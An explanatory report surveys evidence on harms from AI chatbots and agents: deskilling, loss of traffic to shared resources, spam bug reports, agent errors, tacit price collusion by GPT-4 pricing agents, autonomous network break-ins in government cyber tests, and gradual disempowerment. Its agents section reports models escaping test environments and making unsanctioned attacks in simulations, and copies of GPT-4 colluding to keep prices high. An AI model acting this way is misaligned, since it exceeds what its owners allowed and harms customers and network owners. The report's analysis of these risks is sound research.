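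These numbers measure how many people in distress use the product, not how many it has harmed. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will include many such people. To learn whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them, OpenAI would have to compare them with similar people who didn't use it, or who used a different version.

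OpenAI's newest figures measure teenagers' time on ChatGPT rather than their distress. In October 2026 the company said that teens spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, as Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports. The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but the trouble may be among the heaviest users, and the figures don't show how they are doing.

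The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. Its testers had discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but the parents' accounts received no alerts. According to 凤凰网科技 (2026), the technology desk of a Chinese news site, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to work.

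Parents who have sued chatbot companies make a much stronger claim about cause. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT fostered his dependence on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Megan Garcia had made similar allegations about dependence on Character.AI in a suit she filed in 2024, after her 14-year-old son died. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

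A complaint contains one side's allegations, not findings, but the experimental trials cannot disprove them. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout, and the conversations were short. A month of supervised chats with the general public is little evidence of what happens to a teenager in crisis who talks to a chatbot for hours at night. A product could badly harm a few users even if it leaves the average user unaffected.

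### Whether doctors lose skills they already have

In the most often cited study on loss of skill, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined what happened after four Polish endoscopy centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The software is a specialised image tool, not a foundation model, so the study applies to chatbots only by analogy.

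The researchers compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without the software. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts the study.

None of these doctors was likely to notice the decline. Each did about 34 unaided examinations on average in the later period. A doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old rate and about eight at the new rate, a difference that chance alone often produces. The patients would not have noticed either, since a missed growth may cause no symptoms for years.

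But the decline might have had other causes. The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, and the mix of patients may have changed between seasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the finding an early signal and found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found no such loss. It covered 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after their use of similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using the software and in 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using it, and their rate was 36.3% after they stopped. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant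 difference between that final rate and the original one.

The two studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest. For experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the unadjusted range of uncertainty includes odds of detection up to 24% lower, so a moderate drop is still possible. The Polish range runs from 11% to 47% lower. Pedersen and colleagues also had no comparison group, and three of their seven less experienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

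Trainees may benefit from the software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with it later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. However, the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Overall, one study found a worrying result for experienced doctors, a larger study did not replicate it, and there is too little evidence to say much about beginners.

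### Learning to program, and learning at school

People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place, and the experiments on this are better. Anthropic, which sells AI programming tools, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with Trio, a programming library that was new to them. It gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All 52 engineers then took a quiz without AI.

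Engineers who used the AI assistant scored 50% on average, and those who didn't scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill people need to check AI-written code. Those who used the assistant finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Anthropic watched the screen recordings and grouped participants by their habits. Twelve let the assistant write or repair most of the code, and they averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Another twelve asked it about concepts or had it explain its code. Their average, weighted by the size of each group, was about 69%, slightly better than that of the people without AI. But the engineers chose their own habits, and the ones who asked questions may have been more curious. The quiz also came straight after the task,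 so it is weak evidence of what anyone knew a month later.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Here too, the help may not have caused the worse results, because people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for it.

The broadest survey of the evidence for schools and universities is a Stanford University review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026). Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in its starting collection met its standard for testing cause and effect, and 42 of those dealt with tools for students. Schwartz (2026) described the review for the trade newspaper Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*

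Experiments suggest that AI is a better aid to learning when it explains new material than when it does the student's work, though neither use helps consistently. In one, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In others, American college students who used ordinary chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI.

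One study in the review, by Rismanchian and colleagues, gets closer to everyday schoolwork by looking at an online mathematics platform. Some problems on the platform consist of text, which a student can paste into a chatbot, and others involve graphs, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT came out, students began to spend less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. In supervised tests, they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. Since the same students worked on both kinds, a general decline in effort or ability would not easily explain the difference.

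The review also helps explain why students may not notice the problem. In several trials, students enjoyed the AI tools more or found the work lighter, but learned no more than the other students.

This evidence has considerable limits. Most of the papers are preprints, and a language model did the first round of screening. Most of the new studies took place at universities, and only five of the studies of students' tools were in American schools. The follow-up tests that showed lasting gains took place within about a week. The evidence supports a warning against handing homework over to AI, but nobody yet knows whether doing so will leave a generation of pupils knowing less at 18.

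### Fewer visits to the places where answers come from

A chatbot can also harm people who never use it, by drawing visitors away from a shared source of knowledge. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer has no need to open the encyclopedia article behind it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. It blamed AI summaries in search results and the popularity of social video. Its costs were also rising. Earlier in 2025 it reported that the bandwidth it used for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs that collect material for AI models.

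One reader's absence does Wikipedia no harm. But some readers go on to become editors or donors, so fewer readers today could plausibly mean fewer of both in a few years. The fall in page views doesn't show that this has happened.

The evidence is stronger for Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In a 2024 study, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. This makes it more likely that ChatGPT caused the fall, though programmers had other reasons to leave. Good questions declined as well as poor and repetitive ones.

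In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 13 junior developers described the same change, saying that they now ask AI first and turn to forums, documentation or colleagues later. In 12 of the 13 accounts, AI had replaced senior staff as the place to take questions about syntax and libraries. Each developer gets a quicker answer, but an answer in a private chat helps only that person, while one on a public forum also helps others who later have the same problem. The move to private chats also leaves less new human writing for training future models, which is one factor in a feared decline called model collapse.

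### When writing takes a minute and checking takes an hour

Other shared resources suffer from too much attention. Volunteers maintain much of the free software that companies depend on, and they have to read strangers' reports of possible security holes. AI has made these reports much easier to write, but for a long time it did little to make them easier to check.

In a hypothetical case, a report takes one minute to send and one hour to review. If 100 reports arrive and 5 are valid, the senders have spent 100 minutes in total and the reviewer has spent 100 hours, 95 of them wasted. If the project pays $200 for each valid report, senders earn an average of $10 per report for a minute's work, so it makes sense for them to send more even though most are worthless.

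| Valid reports out of 100 | Reviewer's hours in total | Hours wasted | Hours per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 95 | 20 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 80 | 100 | 20 | 1.25 |

The table also shows that better models would solve only part of the problem. If 80 of the 100 reports are valid, the wasted time falls to 20 hours, but the reviewer still has to spend 100 hours reading and then repair 80 holes. That is a much better use of time, and users of the software benefit, but a volunteer with ten free hours a week would still need ten weeks just to read the reports.

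The 5% is close to a real figure. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free program that transfers data on billions of devices, wrote in July 2025 that about 5% of the security reports the project received that year had turned out to be genuine. About 20% looked like careless AI output, so AI doesn't explain all the invalid reports. The project stopped paying for reports in January 2026, one of several measures that overloaded communities have adopted.

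Some AI-assisted reports did help Stenberg's project, curl. In the autumn of 2025, a researcher who used AI tools sent it a long list of possible faults, which led to around 50 repairs. The list was more useful than the poor reports partly because of the tools and partly because the researcher knew what to look for. These figures are at least a year old, and stronger models have probably raised the share of valid reports since then.

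Courts have a similar problem. A lawyer can paste a precedent invented by AI into a filing in seconds, while the other side and the judge have to search for a case that doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such inventions. It held several hundred by the end of 2025. It includes only cases where somebody caught the mistake and a court wrote about it, so it can't show how common the problem is.

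Peer reviewers in science have also started to use AI. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI wrote 21% of the roughly 75,800 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Detectors make mistakes, and Pangram benefits from alarming numbers. But if the estimate is anywhere near right, some reviewers have handled their workload by having a model write their reviews. This saves them time but creates a new risk, because reviewers who rely on the same few models may all overlook the same error.

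### Whether this is the calculator again

People have worried before that new tools would erode skills. Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* points out that writing did not ruin memory and that calculators "didn't destroy math", and argues that schools should ask under what conditions AI helps. In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined the results of 54 studies and found that calculators had not hindered pupils' mathematical skills.

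That is a good reason to doubt predictions of general intellectual decline, but a weaker reason to expect every tool to turn out as calculators did, because some earlier fears proved right. In 2013 the American aviation regulator found that pilots were making more manual handling errors, and told airlines to have them fly by hand more often. Calculators also leave pupils to work out which sum to do, whereas a language model can do the whole assignment.

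The comparison barely applies to the other harms. People didn't grow attached to calculators, and calculators didn't send reports to strangers. Search engines changed how people look things up, but they usually sent readers on to the sites that held the answers, whereas people who ask a chatbot often don't visit those sites.

For skills, a randomized trial would tell the cases apart, but it would be expensive. Researchers would give AI to some learners at random, let them use it for a year or more, then take it away and test everyone. They would also have to ask whether any lost skill still matters, because hardly anyone needs long division today, while somebody has to be able to find errors in AI-written programs.

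Until someone runs such trials, records of supervised tests can help. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from an online practice site, where they can freely use AI, into contests that ban it and are supervised in person. The results are consistent with the qualifying rounds letting through programmers who use AI to add to their practice and keeping out those who use it to avoid practising. If so, supervised exams let a school tell these two groups apart, which it cannot do from AI-assisted assignments alone.

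To test whether emotional reliance on chatbots harms friendships, researchers would need to randomly assign how much people use them, include a group that doesn't use them at all, and follow everyone long enough for any harm to appear. If light users and non-users fared equally well after a year, chatbots would look much more like earlier hobbies that worried parents.

The useful measures of harm to shared resources are the hours spent checking reports for each valid one found and the number of new volunteers. Losing more readers will do Wikipedia little harm if it still attracts as many new editors as before. But if the number of editors also falls, every chatbot that draws on Wikipedia will have a poorer source, which will affect even chatbot users who have never visited the site.

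## Hazards from AI agents that act on their own

An AI agent can place an order or delete a file itself, so a mistake can do damage before anyone has seen it. A chatbot's answer, by contrast, has no effect until somebody acts on it, so a programmer can ignore bad advice and a volunteer can throw out a worthless bug report. Agents also interact with one another, sometimes with bad results that none of their owners intended, and anyone who wants to break into a computer network can use them to do the work at low cost.

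### Mistakes that take effect before anyone checks them

Suppose a clinic's model gets one medicine order in a hundred wrong, and a nurse who reads every draft catches nine mistakes out of ten. One order in every thousand then reaches a patient with a mistake. If the clinic lets an agent place the orders without the nurse's review, that rises to one in every hundred. A test of the model's accuracy would not detect this tenfold increase in risk, because the model is the same.

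Mistakes are also more likely to derail long jobs, because each step builds on the ones before it. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will finish a 20-step job without a mistake about 82% of the time, and a 100-step job about 37% of the time. Agents that check their own work and repair some of their mistakes will do better than this. But models check their own work imperfectly, for the same reason that Kim and colleagues found models marking shared mistakes as correct.

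Owners can keep some control by making the agent ask for approval before it does anything hard to undo, such as paying a bill. This works well if the requests are rare. Someone who has to approve two hundred actions a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

AI developers have disclosed that agents left their test environments and reached other systems, and the European Union is examining these incidents. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute, a research body of the British government, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The simulations don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but they suggest that newer models are not necessarily better at staying within their instructions.

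### Three ways for agents to go wrong together

Developers mostly test agents one at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that this misses failures that only appear when agents meet, and they sort these failures by what the agents are trying to achieve:

- Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it.
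- Conflict happens when agents have different goals and end up with a worse result than they could have had by cooperating.
- Collusion happens when agents cooperate in a setting where other people need them to compete, such as a market.

To demonstrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models then had to clear a path together. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2. Because the researchers set the models up to disagree, we can infer little about real traffic from the failure rate. The experiment does show that two agents can each follow their own rules correctly and still block the ambulance. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become rarer as models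 get better at communicating.

They are less hopeful about conflict, where more capable agents may simply be better at pursuing their owners' interests. For example, an assistant might book a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose later and cancel the rest. This is a nuisance when one person does it, but if thousands do, restaurants will appear fully booked and end up half empty. Restaurants could respond by asking for deposits. In 2024, other researchers tested how well 15 language models could share a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the best models avoided using up the resource in only 54% of cases, though newer models may well do better.

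Collusion is harder for outsiders to notice, because the agents appear to be doing their jobs well. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, but only where both had adopted the software. This makes it unlikely that the programs were merely better at predicting demand. These programs were simpler than language models, however.

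### How two pricing agents can keep prices high

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would do the same. In their game, two firms sell similar products and each sets a price every round. A lower price wins customers from the rival but earns less on each sale. The table, calculated here from the experiment's demand formula, shows what happens when each unit costs a firm $10 to supply.

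| | First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $14.73 | $14.73 | $223 | $223 |
| Both price high | $19.25 | $19.25 | $337 | $337 |
| The first firm undercuts | $16.60 | $19.25 | $412 | $200 |

If the firms competed only once, a high price would not last. Each firm could gain by undercutting the other until both charged $14.73, where neither can do better by changing its price alone. Economists call this the competitive price for the game.

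When firms compete over repeated rounds, a firm that undercuts its rival gains about $75 in that round. If the rival answers with a price war, each firm's profit falls back to $223, and the firm that undercut loses about $114 in every round the war lasts. One round of retaliation therefore outweighs the gain from undercutting, so two firms that expect retaliation can keep the price at $19.25 without speaking to each other. This costs their customers about $4.50 more per unit.

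In the main experiment, separate copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy received its firm's costs, sales and profits, both firms' recent prices, and its own notes from the previous round. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was also an AI model. The two copies could communicate only through their prices.

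The researchers ran the experiment 42 times, half with each of two sets of instructions. In one set, they repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and in the other they pointed out that lower prices usually increase sales volume. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both sets, but were considerably higher under the first, where the firms' combined profits came close to what a single monopolist could have made. Some prices went above the monopoly level, which hurts the firms as well as their customers.

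Fish and colleagues then looked for the reason in the plans that the models had written. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers returned to earlier points in the game and replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, prices rose substantially. This is good evidence that the plans influence prices, but concern about price wars may explain only part of the effect, because fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned them. The price data also support this explanation, since a model tended to cut its price after a rival did and then raise it again over several rounds.

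The researchers report that the finding also holds with the newer model GPT-5.2, and when the two firms use different pricing programs or face different demand. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related result from 2024, in which language models running competing firms divided the products between them without communicating.

The main limitation is that these markets are small and closed. With five firms in the same formula, a firm gains about $174 by undercutting and loses about $108 in each round of the price war, so the war has to last two rounds to deter undercutting. That is harder to sustain, though perhaps less so than one might hope. Real markets also have new competitors and customers who shop around. A few words in the instructions can also influence prices, so a firm could raise or lower them without realising it.

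Competition law is hard to apply here because it usually requires an agreement, and two programs that only monitor each other's prices may never make one. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Some firms will soon have to consider this, since airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have started using generative AI in pricing.

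### What cheap labour does for attackers

Breaking into a well-run company network used to take skilled people, who are scarce. Suppose, for illustration, that a criminal has to pay $20,000 for a break-in. That may be worth paying to attack a bank, but not a dental practice. If a model can attempt the job for $200 and one attempt in ten succeeds, each success costs $2,000 on average. Many more small businesses then become worth attacking, so the hazard grows even if the model is no better than the people it replaces.

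The best evidence on what models can do is the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had its security design reviewed, and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

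Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. That excludes anything a criminal might spend on choosing a target or collecting the money.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders may matter most, because a company that notices an intruder in the first hour can lock it out well before the fifth hour. The test therefore shows that a hardened design alone does not stop these models. It does not show how they would fare against a good security team, which few dental practices have.

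Progress has been fast. In April 2026 the institute had found that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, could attack only "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" networks with any certainty, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hard challenges based on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed at more than half, which leaves room for further progress.

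OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the public version of the model, which has safeguards, refuses 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve still succeeds, and a determined attacker can try repeatedly. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, which should catch some of the people who keep trying.

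None of this protects against open models, because users can remove their safeguards. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, and it has since found a smaller gap. It warns that these findings don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps. If they do, at about the same pace, criminals could have something like GPT-6 Astra without safeguards during 2027.

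The Zero Energy test shows that attackers have gained a good deal since Kapoor and colleagues judged this marginal risk low in 2024. It does not show whether defenders have gained as much. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

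The closest thing to a real test of attack against defence came in October 2026. Researchers using AI had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws were years old and could let a stranger take control of a server without a password. PHP's security team released emergency fixes on 21 October.

Website operators around the world, including government agencies and media organisations, took services offline that day. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that these shutdowns were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked the sites. AI turned the flaws into working attacks for the researchers and helped defenders test the repairs.

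Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The lead was short. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October, four days before the patches came out, and reports "mass activity" soon afterwards. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) also describes active attacks.

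These reports sound worse than what is known to have happened. Attempts against patched servers fail, so there can be many attempts but very few break-ins. Many people feared mass exploitation, but none had been reported by late October. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes operators worldwide patching their servers on a massive scale, which probably helped.

It is too soon, after only a few days, to call this a victory for defenders. Intruders who want to steal data have good reason to stay hidden, and some break-ins are discovered only months later. Many servers also run old versions of PHP, and their owners may be slow to update them or may not know they need to. Still, the episode is evidence that AI can help defenders as well as attackers. If criminals had found the flaws first, the flaws would have been just as dangerous, with no patch to install.

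### Whether people could lose influence gradually

A break-in has a culprit and a date. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe a hazard that has neither. They argue that people could lose control of their own institutions even if no AI system ever attacked anyone or tried to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions such as companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
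2. Competition favours replacing people with AI wherever AI is cheaper or better.
3. As AI replaces people, institutions will need them less and will gradually stop serving them, while people lose the means to object.

A general strike threatens a government's budget within weeks if most of its money comes from taxes on wages. A government that gets its money from a few companies running AI systems can wait out the strike. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens' work and have less reason to look after them.

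The comparison with oil states is weaker than it looks. The paper claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia. Norway also earns a lot from oil, and it looks after its citizens very well. But Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that people can keep their influence if they already have it when the revenue begins. Norway's example is less reassuring for people whose governments never had to listen to them.

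The best objection to the first premise is that people have sources of power besides their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that they will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, adds that AI systems do not own anything by default. If wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and governments can tax it and share it out.

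This reply works better against the claim that everyone would lose power than against the claim that most people would. Votes can lose their effect if decisions are made elsewhere. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people keep their voting rights and formal authority while automated processes make the decisions. A minister who signs five hundred AI-written decisions a day would be in that position. Even according to the critical essay, only a small fraction of people own much capital, and extreme concentration of power is a serious risk. For someone with no shares or influence, it would make little difference whether AI systems or a few hundred rich people were in charge.

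Competition can push businesses to hand decisions to AI agents. If one delivery firm's managers take a day to change a route and a rival's agent takes a minute, the first firm will lose customers until it lets an agent decide too. Its managers may think this unwise and still do it, because otherwise the firm would go out of business.

The essay argues, however, that competition need not be so fierce. Only a few companies and countries lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and the leaders deal with one another repeatedly. The same reasoning explains how two sellers can keep prices high, though here cooperation would help the public. The leaders could agree not to hand certain decisions to AI, and each would keep to the agreement for fear that breaking it would lead the others to break it too.

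The objection depends on there being few competitors. The essay's own best case for Kulveit and colleagues' argument has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt the models. Today's market, with several companies close together at the top, looks more like that than like a duopoly. Restraint among the leaders would be hard to maintain if any of the others could break it.

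A further objection is that handing decisions to AI may be good for people. If AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people want, they could run a health service better than its present managers. The essay estimates that a future in which aligned AI leaves everyone powerless is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That number is a personal guess, but the point behind it is good, because Kulveit and colleagues have to explain why people with reliable advisers would not hear about the problem in time to act.

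*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the third step. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, each loss of influence leads to the next, and hardly anything counteracts the losses. People losing out to a new technology have often organised against it, and a slow change gives them more time to do so. But they may not notice a slow change until they have lost much of their bargaining power. A fall in the share of government revenue that comes from wages would be a useful early sign. *Token Taxes* proposes taxing AI use before that share falls far, on the grounds that a government will have less reason to help its citizens once it no longer depends on them.

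## Why some feared hazards have not arrived

Nobody can yet tell whether people are gradually losing influence to AI, because a slow harm is hard to detect in its early years. Some older warnings are easier to check. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use its GPT-2 model to mass-produce fake news. Since then, people have predicted that deepfakes would decide elections, that AI models would get worse as they trained on one another's output, and that AI would cause mass unemployment. None of this has happened on the scale feared, for reasons that differ from case to case.

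### Four explanations for a missing harm

Suppose pharmacists warn that parents who ask chatbots about fever medicine will give their children too much. A year later, hospitals report no rise in overdoses. There are four possible explanations:

- The predicted mechanism was wrong. Parents do ask chatbots, but they read the label on the bottle before giving the medicine.
- Something prevented the harm. For example, the developer trained the chatbot to send parents to a pharmacist.
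- The harm is late. Few parents ask chatbots about medicine yet.
- The harm came in a form nobody measured. The chatbots recommend doses that are too low, so children stay ill for longer, but the hospitals count only overdoses.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and whether the developer can safely remove the safeguard depends on which ones are. If parents always read the label, the developer could safely let the chatbot answer, but if the safeguard prevented the overdoses, removing it would put children in hospital.

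Successful prevention looks like a false alarm because people notice the inconvenience but not the harm it prevents. If a chatbot's refusals prevent 40 child overdoses a year in a country that usually has 1,000, the total stays at about 1,000 and nobody can identify the 40 children. Thousands of parents, however, remember that the chatbot refused to help them. Some writers call this the preparedness paradox. A developer can also mistakenly take credit for preventing a harm that would never have occurred, because the hospital figures would look the same.

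Researchers can separate the explanations by comparing people with and without the safeguard, heavy and light users of the chatbot, or users and non-users.

| Explanation | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The mechanism was wrong | No extra overdoses, even where many parents use a chatbot without the safeguard |
| Something prevented the harm | More overdoses where chatbots lack the safeguard |
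| The harm is late | Few overdoses so far, but more among the earliest and heaviest users |
| Nobody measured the harm | Users' children do worse than other children in some other way |

It can be hard to find a good example of what happens without a safeguard. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits, and few computers failed on 1 January. Critics pointed out that countries that had spent little, such as Italy, also had few failures, which suggests that much of the work was unnecessary. But Italian companies probably used a lot of software that its foreign makers had already repaired, so Italy doesn't show what would have happened without the repairs.

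### GPT-2 and the fake news that did not follow

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs, which was impressive at the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It therefore released the model in stages, starting with a version about a twelfth of the full size in February, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November.

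By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", even though the model was capable of it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version.

OpenAI's staged release probably wasn't what prevented the harm. In August 2019, two young researchers from Brown University published their own replica of the full-size model, which they estimated had cost about $50,000 in computing. From November anyone could download the original, and OpenAI could not recall it. If only withholding the model had prevented a wave of fake news, the wave should have come in 2020, but it did not.

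The feared deluge of misinformation did not come with later models either. News outlets expected one when Meta released the far more powerful LLaMA in 2023. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that they knew of no evidence by late 2024 that anyone had used LLaMA or another language model to persuade voters on a large scale. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had stopped five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models. It judged that the models had not helped any of them reach a meaningfully larger audience, though OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion and can only assess the operations it catches.

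Spam is one feared hazard that has arrived. The worthless bug reports that overwhelmed volunteer programmers are close to what OpenAI feared, though they came several years later and from better models. Email fraud has also become easier. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants, 54% of those sent personalised phishing emails that AI had researched and written by itself clicked on the link. The rate was the same for emails written by human experts and 12% for ordinary spam.

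The warning was wrong about GPT-2 itself, and after seven years we can be fairly confident of that. The fear of spam and fraud came true only with later models. There is still no good evidence that later models have led to mass propaganda, but we should be less confident here because successful propagandists hide what they do. The staged release was still not foolish, because OpenAI could not know in February 2019 what people would do with the model, and waiting nine months did the public little harm.

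### Election deepfakes in 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying it. Many countries held elections that year. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation crisis, and they later checked this prediction against all 78 cases of AI use in elections that the magazine WIRED had collected worldwide.

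The study found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In 22 cases, candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, and in 19 of those they seemed to be trying to improve their material, for example by producing a speech in another language. One candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis used an AI clone of it to talk to voters, and told them he was doing so.

For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The estimate never exceeded a few hundred dollars. The marginal risk from AI was therefore small, since a determined liar could already have made similar content. Someone in India made the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi appear to predict victory for his opponent by cutting the word "not" out of a genuine video. The News Literacy Project,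 an American nonprofit, found that such "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-made content in the misinformation it recorded about the 2024 US election.

The cost estimates have a weakness, which is that a few hundred dollars is cheap for one video but not for ten thousand. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about demand is meant to answer this. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People mostly believe and share false stories that fit what they already think.
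2. They have limited time, and strong partisans already have plenty of such stories to choose from.
3. Extra fakes therefore compete for the attention of the same partisans, and rarely reach or convince anyone else.

If this is right, demand limits how far political falsehood spreads, so making more of it changes little. That would explain why crude fakes do so well, since a viewer who wants to believe a video doesn't examine it closely.

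The argument is strongest for polarised countries with close races, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. It is weaker where voters know little about the candidates, or where only one side could previously afford to produce propaganda. It is also weak for lies that people can believe without already sympathising with the message. In January 2024 many New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A Biden supporter might have believed the call because it sounded like Biden. Nobody knows whether it kept anyone at home. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million under rules that apply whether or not a call uses AI.

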